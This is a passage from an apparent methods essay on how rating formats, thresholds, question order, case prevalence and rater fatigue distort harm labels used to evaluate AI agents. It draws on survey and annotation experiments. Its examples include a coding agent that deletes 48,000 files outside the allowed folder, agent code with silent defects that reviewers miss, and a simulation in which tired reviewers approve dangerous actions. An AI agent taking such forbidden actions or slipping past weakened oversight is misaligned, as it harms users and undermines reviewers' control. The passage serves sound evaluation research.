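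The midpoint of a scale can serve the same purposes. In the climate survey, Bottoni and Aizpurua found that the numbering affected the use of the midpoint most when people rated the impact on their own country. They suggest that this impact is harder to judge than the impact on oneself or the world. If so, some people chose the midpoint because they found the question hard, and an analyst who treats it as "moderate" would misinterpret their answers.

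There is little direct evidence on how an "unsure" option changes harm labels. The closest result is from Ali and colleagues, whose models became slightly less toxic when the training data included neutral answers (0.225 against 0.198 without them), a difference they describe as statistically marginal. How researchers treat undecided people can also change a comparison, as it did in the 1941 allow/forbid experiment.

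The harm rate depends on how the developer counts "unsure" labels. If raters label 20 of 100 sessions harmful, 65 safe and 15 unsure, the harm rate is 20% when the developer counts the unsure sessions as safe, 24% when the developer drops them, and 35% when the developer counts them as harmful. A cautious developer may have good reasons to count them as harmful, but a reader who sees only "35% harmful" would not know that raters were unsure about 15 of those 35 sessions.

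### How a threshold decides the verdict

A 0–100 scale keeps the most detail about severity, but a developer who wants a harm rate still has to turn the scores into labels. Suppose ten raters score the file deletion as follows (the numbers are invented):

10, 25, 35, 40, 40, 45, 65, 80, 90, 95

The ten scores average 52.5, although no rater gave a score between 46 and 64. An analyst can compare this average with a threshold, or label each rater's score safe or harmful and take the majority label.

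| Threshold for "harmful" | Raters at or above it | Majority label | Label based on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 of 10 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 50 | 4 of 10 | Safe | Harmful |
| 70 | 3 of 10 | Safe | Safe |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 changes the majority verdict, even though no rater changes a score. At a threshold of 50, the verdict also depends on whether the scores are averaged before the threshold is applied or each score is first converted to a vote. The three highest scores pull the average above 50, but each counts as only one vote in the majority.

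The threshold can decide which of two agents looks safer. Suppose raters score 100 sessions from each agent, and the analyst sorts the sessions by average score.

| Average score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 60 sessions | 40 sessions |
| 30 to 49 | 10 sessions | 30 sessions |
| 50 to 69 | 10 sessions | 20 sessions |
| 70 or above | 20 sessions | 10 sessions |

With a threshold of 30, the harm rate is 40% for agent A and 60% for agent B. At 50, it is 30% for both. At 70, it is 20% for A and 10% for B. Agent A causes severe harm more often, while B causes minor harm more often, and the harm rate at a single threshold doesn't show this difference. A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could make either agent look better.

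The answer to a yes-or-no question still depends on where each rater draws the line between safe and harmful. A rater who gives a deletion a harm score of 45 might answer "harmful" with a private threshold of 40 and "safe" with one of 50. If a new group of raters is stricter, the share of actions labeled harmful will rise even if the agent behaves as before, and readers can't tell why from the labels alone.

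The right threshold depends on what the label is for. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the people who use the labels should decide how to resolve unclear cases, because a content moderator may want to remove anything that is toxic under a reasonable interpretation. A filter for an agent that can permanently delete files could also use a low threshold, since a needless warning takes a few seconds of the user's time, while a missed deletion may erase years of photos. For a published comparison of agents, a developer can set the threshold before collecting any ratings and also report the harm rate at a few other thresholds, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

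## Agreeing by default, saving effort and accepting suggested labels

Raters may pick a label because it agrees with the statement on the screen, lets them finish the case sooner, or is the one a model has already selected, rather than by comparing the case with a threshold. Any of these habits can change the harm rate even when raters' opinions of the cases stay the same.

### Agreeing with any statement

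Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or say yes to a question regardless of its content. Researchers can't detect it from a single answer, because a rater who agrees that "this action is harmful" may believe it. They can detect it by randomly giving one group a statement and another group its opposite, as in the split-ballot experiment on who is to blame for crime. More people agreed with one statement than disagreed with its opposite, so some would apparently have agreed with either.

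*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) describes three explanations for acquiescence, the tendency to agree by default, each with some evidence. Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others assume that the researchers believe the statement, and defer to them. The third explanation is satisficing, in which people stop early to save effort. Because people tend to look first for reasons why a statement is true, those who stop early end up agreeing. Acquiescence and satisficing therefore overlap but are not the same. A rater can study the whole record and still agree out of deference, and clicking "safe" every time can save effort without involving agreement with anything.

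How much people agree by default depends partly on where researchers recruit them. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated an experiment by Seth Hill and Molly Roberts in which people judged claims about American politics, worded either positively (for example, "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or negatively ("Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump"). The positive wording raised measured belief in the claims by 14.7 percentage points in the original survey and by 11.7 points in a new survey on the same online platform, but by only 4.9 points on a higher-quality panel.

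On the first platform, people who reported a postgraduate degree agreed by default most often, which contradicts decades of earlier research. The pattern did not appear on the better panel, so Cruz and colleagues attribute it to careless respondents and people who lied about their education. On the first platform, the pattern was weaker but still present among people who passed every attention check, so a developer who recruits raters from a poor panel can't rely on these checks to solve the problem.

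Suppose 10% of answers are automatic agreement, and the other 90% come from raters who consider the cases and find 20% of them harmful. Counting agreement with "This action is harmful" would give a harm rate of 28%, while counting disagreement with "This action is safe" would give 18%.

### Asking about harm directly

A direct question such as "How harmful was this action?", with the options "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely", can replace "This action is harmful: agree or disagree". This removes the statement that invites agreement. It also saves raters a step, because the agree/disagree version makes them decide how harmful the action was and then convert that into a level of agreement.

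Raters can convert a judgment of harm into a level of agreement in different ways. One who considers the deletion of the 48,000 files slightly harmful might choose "agree", because slight harm is still harm, or "neither agree nor disagree", because that option is in the middle. "Strongly agree" could mean that the harm was great or that the rater is certain. Responses to a statement about a middle level are even more ambiguous, since people could disagree that the deletion was "moderately harmful" either because they thought it did no harm or because they thought it was a catastrophe.

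Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. Respondents answered questions on the same topics twice, about an hour apart, and the researchers randomly assigned the format of the second set. They used the correlations among the answers to estimate each question's reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. Validity is the share of this systematic variation that reflects people's opinions rather than their habits with a particular format. The question's quality is the product of the two. For example, a question with a reliability of 0.74 and a validity of 0.65 has a quality of 0.48, so about half of the variation in its answers reflects differences of opinion.

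The table shows the range of quality for the questions in each experiment, averaged across countries.

| Topic | Countries | Direct questions | Agree/disagree questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.21–0.76 | 0.18–0.48 |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 (from "not at all true" to "very true") |
| Admitting immigrants | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

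The figure of 0.21 comes from a question about how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. One of the agree/disagree versions did better, at 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what doctors were hiding. A direct question probably won't help a rater much either if the record doesn't show what the agent did.

Direct questions still have an advantage, but it is somewhat smaller than the highest figures suggest. One set of direct questions about admitting immigrants had a quality of 0.85–0.89 in the main interview, but only 0.76–0.77 when some respondents answered it again afterwards. The agree/disagree questions also came after the main interview, so the fairer comparison is 0.76 against about 0.5. The two formats also differed in content, since the direct questions asked how many people the country should admit and the agree/disagree statements said it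 should admit "more".

Acquiescence does not fully explain why direct questions do better than agree/disagree questions. In the experiment about jobs, validity was close to 1 in both formats, and the direct questions did better because they produced less random error. This fits the idea that people find it hard to convert a judgment into a level of agreement.

*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) reports that in the 2012 American National Election Study, direct questions about political efficacy (the sense that one can influence politics) were no more reliable or valid than agree/disagree questions, even among the people most likely to agree by default. Direct questions are still the safer choice, because they did no worse in that study and much better in most of the European comparisons.

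The main alternative is a balanced scale, which keeps the agree/disagree format but reverses half of the statements. In the example above, averaging the two versions gives a harm rate of 23%, which is better than 28% but still above 20% because half of the automatic answers count as "harmful". Saris and colleagues object that balancing places people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, although nobody knows whether they belong there. Reversed statements can also be harder to answer. In the experiment about doctors, two of the three statements had a quality of about 0.4 with the word "usually" and about 0.2 with "rarely".

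Balancing does show how much acquiescence there is. That matters when researchers relate one attitude to another, because people who agree with everything make unrelated attitudes look connected. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which acquiescence could severely distort such relationships and even reverse their direction. The results also depended on whether the scales were balanced and which statistical model was used, so balancing alone doesn't solve the problem.

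Cruz and colleagues recommend randomizing the direction of the statement if researchers must use an agree/disagree question. They usually prefer to show both versions of a claim and ask which is more likely to be true. For a two-option harm label, the equivalent is "Was this action harmful or safe?", which names both answers. The yes/no question "Was this action harmful?" is shorter but still lets people say yes by default.

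### When "harmful" opens a form

Raters can also answer "no" to save effort. Suppose a survey asks whether someone bought a coat last month, and every "yes" leads to questions about the price, the shop and the color. By the time the survey gets to shoes, the respondent has learned that "no" is quicker. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing a layout where the follow-up questions come right after each "yes" with one where all the yes-or-no questions come first. In the second layout, respondents don't learn that a "yes" leads to more questions until they have finished the yes-or-no questions.

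Frauke Kreuter and colleagues compared these layouts in 2011, and Roger Tourangeau, Stephanie Eckman and others published related studies in 2012 and 2014. Kern and colleagues cite this work as evidence that respondents give incorrect answers to reduce the burden of a survey.

Many labeling tasks could create the same incentive. A rater who clicks "harmful" might have to fill in a form with the type of harm, its severity and a short explanation, while a rater who clicks "safe" goes straight to the next case. Suppose a rater has 200 cases that take 15 seconds each, and the form takes another 30 seconds. A rater who finds 40 harmful cases would need 70 minutes, but one who labels everything "safe" would need only 50. With a fixed payment per case, the second rater would earn 40% more per hour.

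The survey findings suggest that the form would lower the harm rate, and more so once raters had seen it a few times. The effect should be largest for borderline cases, where "safe" is easy to defend, and should mostly disappear if both labels led to forms of the same length. These are predictions, because the survey studies did not involve harm labels. Testing them would require a randomly assigned group without the form. A fall in harm labels during the task would not be enough evidence, because Beck found that people became slightly less likely to label posts hateful or offensive as they went on, in a task that had no such form.

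### Correcting a model's suggestions

In the closest labeling experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States each checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", which participants had to mark as correct or wrong. The researchers had prepared all the figures, which let them decide where the errors would be. A random half of the participants also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

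People who had to enter a value marked fewer suggestions as wrong, as the survey research predicts. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% when participants had to enter a value and 66% when they did not, and the difference disappeared in models that controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task. Some participants may have started looking for the correct value and found that the suggestion was right.

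This result shows that extra work can change how often people report a problem without making them less accurate overall. If a form had the same effect on harm labels, raters would report harm less often, but a developer who checked only their accuracy would not notice.

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether each suggestion is correct and another group correct those marked wrong. A developer could do the same with harm labels by having one group choose "harmful" or "safe" and a second group fill in the forms.

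How often people caught an error depended on what they needed to know.

| Error in the suggested value | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the labeling rules | 31% |

Most people missed the error that required them to apply the rules, even though the instructions explained the rules and a summary stayed at the bottom of every screen. The experiment used only ten tables, so each percentage rests on very few of them, and this one might reflect an unusually difficult table. But harm labels usually depend on rules too. If a model had already marked the file deletion "safe", raters might notice that its summary gave the wrong number of files but miss that the policy forbids deleting anything outside the test folder.

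Two of the experiment's other random variations made no meaningful difference. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so participants don't seem to have decided early whether to trust the AI.

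Attitudes to AI were a better predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favorable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task. Skeptics caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to rely only on their own staff to check an automated judge, since people who build AI probably view it more favorably than most.

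The experiment can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes without suggestions, because everyone in it saw them. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic when people corrected suggested labels than when they labeled from scratch. If several raters see the same wrong suggestion, they may all accept it, and their agreement will make the label look reliable. A developer can check for this by hiding the suggestion from some randomly chosen raters and comparing how often each group labels actions harmful.

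### Approving an agent's work

People who use AI agents make similar judgments when an agent asks for permission to run a command. Approving takes less effort than refusing, which stops the work and may require the user to explain why or find another solution. The request also implies that the command is a sensible next step. Because both of these favor approval, a developer who counted every approved command as "safe" would probably underestimate how often the agent did something harmful.

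*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study of how people check a coding agent's finished work, which is related to approving its commands but gives the reviewer more to examine. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks its code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

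Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Most of these participants had not just clicked through. The table shows how far they got in the 71 tasks.

| What participants did | Tasks |
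|---|---|
| Checked more than the study required | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop was from those who checked at all to those who checked something relevant. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Many people ran general checks or asked the agent to check its own code, and were apparently reassured by the result.

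The success rate depended heavily on the defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in the billing task, so the overall figure is a weak guide to how often people miss errors in ordinary work. The more useful finding, about confidence, suggests that asking users whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. It matches the earlier study of Magentic-UI, in which a new display made people more confident in wrong answers. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had fixed a defect. Among the 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, thoroughness ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

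Scrutiny may also fade quickly when nothing goes wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second figure comes from six people.

If uneventful reviews make people less careful, asking for approval more often could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026) simulates this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a set number of requests, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. If the decline starts after 25 requests, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

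A filter decides which of 125 actions go to the reviewer and approves the rest automatically. The filter lets dangerous actions through when it sends the reviewer few requests, but sending many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions.

| Requests before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
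|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part in Turan's study. Turan alone labeled the actions, a language model scored how risky they were, and the fatigue curve is an assumption. The three reviewers whose moderate agreement Turan reports (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52) were characters played by a language model. The conclusion that reviewing everything is less safe follows largely from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also never recovers after a break, which probably exaggerates fatigue for someone who handles a few requests an hour.

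The simulation is therefore a reason to study fatigue, but its percentages don't show how many approval requests an agent should make. A study with people could randomly assign each participant to see the same dangerous command after 5, 50 or 200 routine ones, then count how many in each group approve it.

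## The order and mix of cases a rater sees

A rater usually labels a batch of cases and often answers several questions about each. The order of the questions, the order of the cases and the share of harmful cases in the batch can all change the labels, even if the questions and records stay the same. For example, a developer could ask whether the coding agent's deletion of 48,000 files was harmful before or after asking whether it broke the user's rules. The rater could see that session right after a catastrophe or a routine task, and in a batch where half the sessions are harmful or almost none are.

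Nearly all the experiments on these effects used tweets, short texts, moral dilemmas or colored dots. They show that labels can shift, but not how much labels of AI agents' records would shift.

### Five layouts for the same two questions

Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a tweet-labeling task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 of the 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. In each version, every tweet received three labels for hate speech and three for offensive language.

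| Version | Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, with buttons for hate speech, offensive language and neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all of them | 54.4% | 33.5% |
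| E | Offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all of them | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters gave the same tweets a quarter more hate-speech labels in version D than in version A. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset, because three earlier raters had disagreed about 64% of these tweets.

Swapping the order of the two questions made little difference. Versions B and C differ only in which question came first, and their results are 0.3 points apart for offensive language and 1.4 points apart for hate speech. The paper reports the 1.4-point gap as clearly significant, but it could be due to chance. With about 9,000 labels per version, the gap is only about two standard errors. Labels from the same person also tend to resemble each other, which makes the evidence weaker still.

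Putting everything on one screen mattered more. Version A had the lowest share of both labels, although raters could select both for the same tweet. Some may have clicked the first button that fit and moved on (satisficing). Others may have seen "hateful" and "offensive" side by side, focused on the difference, and picked whichever fit better. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and say they should have included a version with the buttons in the opposite order. They suspect the one-screen layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

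Raters in versions D and E went through the same tweets twice, and the second pass also seems to lower the share they label offensive or hateful. Raters labeled 59.0% of tweets offensive when they judged offensiveness on the first pass and 54.4% when they judged it on the second. For hate speech, the shares were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues think fatigue may explain why models trained or tested on some of these labels did worse, but they did not test this.

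A form for judging agents could easily have the same problem. If it lists "harmful", "broke the user's rules" and "exposed private data" as boxes to tick, raters may tick one box and stop. Three separate yes-or-no questions would probably produce more labels of each kind. A developer who switched from tick boxes to separate questions between two model releases could mistake the increase in labels for worse behavior by the newer model.

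### Models trained on each version

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of BERT classifiers on the labels from each version. BERT is an early language model with about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained each classifier ten times and averaged the results.

The classifiers' overall scores were similar. On test labels pooled from all five versions, balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a classifier predicts correctly. Classifiers did no better on test labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from the other versions, so they had not simply learned labeling patterns specific to one layout.

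The classifiers' individual predictions differed more. For offensive language, the predictions of classifiers trained on versions B to E agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.86 and 0.90. Agreement between these classifiers and those trained on version A was only 0.68 to 0.75. This is good evidence that the one-screen layout changed what the classifiers learned. The evidence for hate speech is weaker. Alpha was between 0.75 and 0.84 for every pair of versions, and it is unclear how much of the disagreement is noise without a comparison between two groups of raters who used the same layout.

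Scores also depended on which version produced the test labels. Offensive-language classifiers scored below average on labels from version A, whereas hate-speech classifiers scored highest on them. The same classifier could therefore look better or worse depending on the arrangement of buttons shown to the people who labeled the test set. This problem also applies to current models, even though they may learn differently from BERT, because the test labels differ whichever model a developer evaluates.

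### When one answer decides whether there is another question

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers seemed to show a much larger effect of question order. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) studied how the structure of a hate-speech task affects the labels. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a conference presentation of preliminary results from this work, describes 1,007 raters who each labeled 20 tweets. The experiment used three layouts, each with and without a "don't know" option.

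Kern and colleagues later gave a confusing summary of the results. They write that asking about hate speech first led to more hate-speech labels and fewer offensive-language labels than using one screen, and that the opposite happened when the order was reversed. But in their figures, the shares of both labels were lower when offensive language came first.

The layouts probably explain this. When the hate-speech question came first, raters saw the offensive-language question only if they had answered "no". When the offensive-language question came first, they saw the hate-speech question only if they had answered "yes". "Offensive" in the summary therefore probably means "offensive but not hateful", so adding the two shares gives the percentage of tweets that raters found objectionable at all.

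| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first, second question after "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first, second question after "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

Raters may have given whichever first answer spared them another question. In the second layout, answering that a tweet was hate speech ended the questions about it, and hate-speech labels rose by 5.3 points compared with the single question. In the third, answering that a tweet wasn't offensive ended the questions, and the total fell by 8.2 points. Survey respondents also avoid answering "yes" when they learn that it leads to more questions. The order of the questions and the effort each answer required changed together, so this experiment alone can't show which mattered.

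In versions B and C of the 2023 task, everyone answered both questions whatever their first answer, and reversing the order moved the hate-speech share by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 points in the 2022 experiment. The tweets also differed, but the simplest explanation is that most of the 2022 effect came from letting raters skip a question. For a developer who wants to know both whether an action was harmful and whether it broke the rules, the order of the questions therefore probably matters less than whether one answer causes raters to skip the other question.

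### How one case affects the next

The tweets a rater has already seen can change how they judge the next one. Eckman and colleagues compared labels for moderately hateful tweets that followed either milder or worse ones. Raters called 51% of these tweets hate speech after the milder tweets, but only 33% after the worse ones. This is a contrast effect, in which a case seems worse when the cases before it were milder. The 18-point gap is larger than any difference among the five layouts, though its size may depend on the few tweets the researchers used.

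Raters can also show the opposite effect, called assimilation, in which they judge a case as more similar to the previous one than they otherwise would. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalyzed existing datasets and found influences in both directions. They tested whether a person's previous label helped to predict their next one, after accounting for the label experts had given the next item.

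In two of the datasets, people chose between two answers, judging either whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events had happened first. Mathur and colleagues excluded people who had given the same answer to every item. Among the rest, giving one answer made people less likely to give it again on the next item. If the chance of repeating an answer would otherwise have been 50%, it fell to about 45% in the first task and 37% in the second.

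Contrast could explain this, but so could the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. Someone who has just labeled four sessions "safe" may feel that a harmful one is due. If contrast is responsible, the effect should depend on how bad the previous case was, whereas the gambler's fallacy would make it depend only on the rater's earlier labels.

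In another dataset, people used a slider to rate how well a translation captured the original meaning. Here, people tended to give a higher score after a high one. Mathur and colleagues sorted translations by the score the same person had given the previous one. Scores were 0.18 standard deviations lower after a translation in the bottom third than after one in the top third. Averaging the scores of 15 people reduced the gap only to 0.12, because everyone had seen the translations in the same order. Among careful raters, the effect faded over a batch of 100 translations, perhaps because they had learned how to use the slider.

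The button task showed contrast and the slider task showed assimilation, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so the response format may not be the cause. A third kind of task, rating the emotions in news headlines, showed no clear effect once Mathur and colleagues excluded people whose ratings matched the experts' poorly. Raters gave each headline seven ratings, so six others came between one rating of anger and the next. This may have weakened the effect, although the dataset was also small.

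Expertise doesn't seem to prevent order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups saw moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem. The order affected all the groups about equally. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, apparently because some of them fitted their principles to the judgments they had just made. A panel of safety experts might likewise write a stricter rule about deletions if the first session they discussed was a disaster.

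### Whether raters label less harm as they go on

A case's position in the batch may also affect how it is judged, regardless of what came just before it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, using 44,550 labels from 908 people in the five-version experiment. The 50th tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language.

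These effects are small, but they could distort a comparison. Suppose a rater judges 25 sessions from agent A and then 25 from agent B. If harm labels declined at the same rates, agent B's measured harm rate would be 1.4 to 2.3 points too low.

Boredom or fatigue could produce such a decline, since calling a tweet acceptable is an easy default. However, the decline may not be real. The researchers put the tweets in random order, but everyone who labeled a batch saw the same order. If the early tweets happened to be nastier, raters would label more of them hateful, and the result would look like fatigue. The published standard errors also appear to treat all the labels as independent, even though each tweet received 15 of them. Correcting for this would probably more than double the uncertainty, so the decline for hate speech could be due to chance and the decline for offensive language would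 be borderline.

The pattern across versions doesn't establish the cause of the decline either. The decline was significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label. Among the five hate-speech results, it was steepest in version E, where raters judged hate speech on their second pass through the tweets, which fits fatigue. But offensive language showed no significant decline in version D, where raters judged it on their second pass. Beck and colleagues describe fatigue or boredom as a possible cause and acknowledge that they can't test this with their data. Giving each rater a different random order would have separated the effect of a tweet's position from the effect of the tweet itself.

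### When harmful cases become rare

The mix of cases can change labels even if their order is random. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people often broaden a category when examples of it become rare. They call this prevalence-induced concept change.

In the experiment closest to harm labeling, 84 Harvard students acted as members of an ethics board. Each student approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which the researchers had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using ratings from several hundred other people. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually make them itch. A third of the proposals were unethical for the first 96 decisions. That share then stayed the same for half of the students and fell in steps to about 4% for the other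 half.

Students who saw fewer unethical proposals over time became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, which were no worse than before but were now among the worst they saw. Students who saw a steady mix rejected ambiguous proposals about as often at the end as at the beginning.

In a similar experiment with computer-generated faces, 48 students became more likely to call neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rare. The researchers examined the effect most thoroughly with colored dots, which ranged from very purple to very blue. In the basic version, 21 students judged 1,000 dots. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students this share later fell to 6%, and they began to call purplish dots blue.

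The researchers then changed the dot experiment in several ways to see whether the effect would disappear.

| Change to the experiment | Participants | What happened to the range of dots people called blue |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | It still widened |
| An instruction to judge the same dot the same way later | 91, including the next condition and two comparison groups | It still widened |
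| The same instruction, plus $10 for the five most consistent people | Included above | It still widened, but somewhat less |
| A sudden drop in blue dots instead of a gradual one | 37 | It still widened |
| More blue dots instead of fewer | 22 | It narrowed |

The bonus helped a little. In the statistical model, the estimated effect was about 30% smaller with both the instruction and the bonus than with neither, and about 27% larger with the instruction alone. The groups were small and a chance at $10 is a modest reward, so a better incentive might do more.

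Warnings, instructions and payment may also do more to keep a rater's standard fixed when judging harm than when judging colors. The dots appeared for half a second, and nobody can write down exactly where blue begins. A rater judging an agent can use a rule such as "any permanent deletion outside the test folder is harmful". Levari and colleagues did not test warnings, instructions or payment with the ethics proposals, so it is unclear whether an explicit rule would keep the standard fixed.

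It is also unclear how much this effect differs from contrast between neighboring cases. When unethical proposals are rare, an ambiguous proposal usually follows an innocent one, and that alone could make it look worse. The difference matters to developers because putting one extreme case before each borderline case would counteract contrast between neighbors but might do little about a standard that raters had formed over hundreds of cases.

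### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

A rater might label more cases harmful because they have become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or because they have started calling milder cases harmful. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these explanations.

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of harmful cases that the rater labels harmful, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of harmless cases that the rater labels harmful. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

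Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the rater tells harmful cases from harmless ones. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate alone.) The decision threshold, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], is zero for a rater whose miss rate equals their false-alarm rate, and negative for one who calls cases harmful more readily.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) |
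|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| With a lower threshold | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| With less sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The second rater is as good as the first at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. But if 10% of all cases are harmful, the first rater will report a harm rate of about 23%, and the second will report 37%. Most of the increase comes from harmless cases being rated harmful, because there are many more harmless cases.

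Calculating these measures requires knowing which cases are harmful. Levari and colleagues saw no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable, so they did not calculate the measures. The same problem arises with "Was the deletion harmful?", though not with factual questions about what the agent deleted.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

People who screen luggage or medical images often miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is the opposite of the students' mistake. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated airport task from 2007 in which people missed a considerably larger share of weapons when 2% of bags held a gun or knife than when 50% did. This was mainly because they had become more reluctant to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

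Lyu and colleagues suspected that the difference came from feedback, which tells people after each decision whether they were right. They recruited 60 people online and analyzed data from 51. Each person judged two series of 600 dots, one with feedback and one without. In both series, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did.

When blue dots became rare, people called more dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier experiments, and fewer with feedback. Their sensitivity stayed almost the same, so the change was mainly in their threshold for calling a dot blue. The researchers had defined the right answers by simply dividing the color range in the middle, and the feedback taught people that division.

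A second experiment with 48 people used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people stricter when the target shape became rare. Without feedback, people accepted a wider range of shapes, unless they had already done the series with feedback, in which case they kept their stricter standard.

Lyu and colleagues propose that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a person may notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so the person becomes more cautious about saying "blue". This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not measure what people were monitoring.

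The students on the ethics board may have felt that a reviewer ought to reject a certain number of proposals, without changing their minds about what is ethical. One way to test this would be to also ask them for a judgment that has no expected number of rejections, such as which of two proposals is worse.

Feedback made a similar difference in another kind of search task. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among many Ls. With feedback, 106 people missed the T more often when it appeared in 20% of the displays than when it appeared in 80%. Among 98 people without feedback, misses did not reliably change, but false reports of a T became more common when it was rare. The two groups were in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is weaker than if people had been randomly assigned to receive feedback or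 not.

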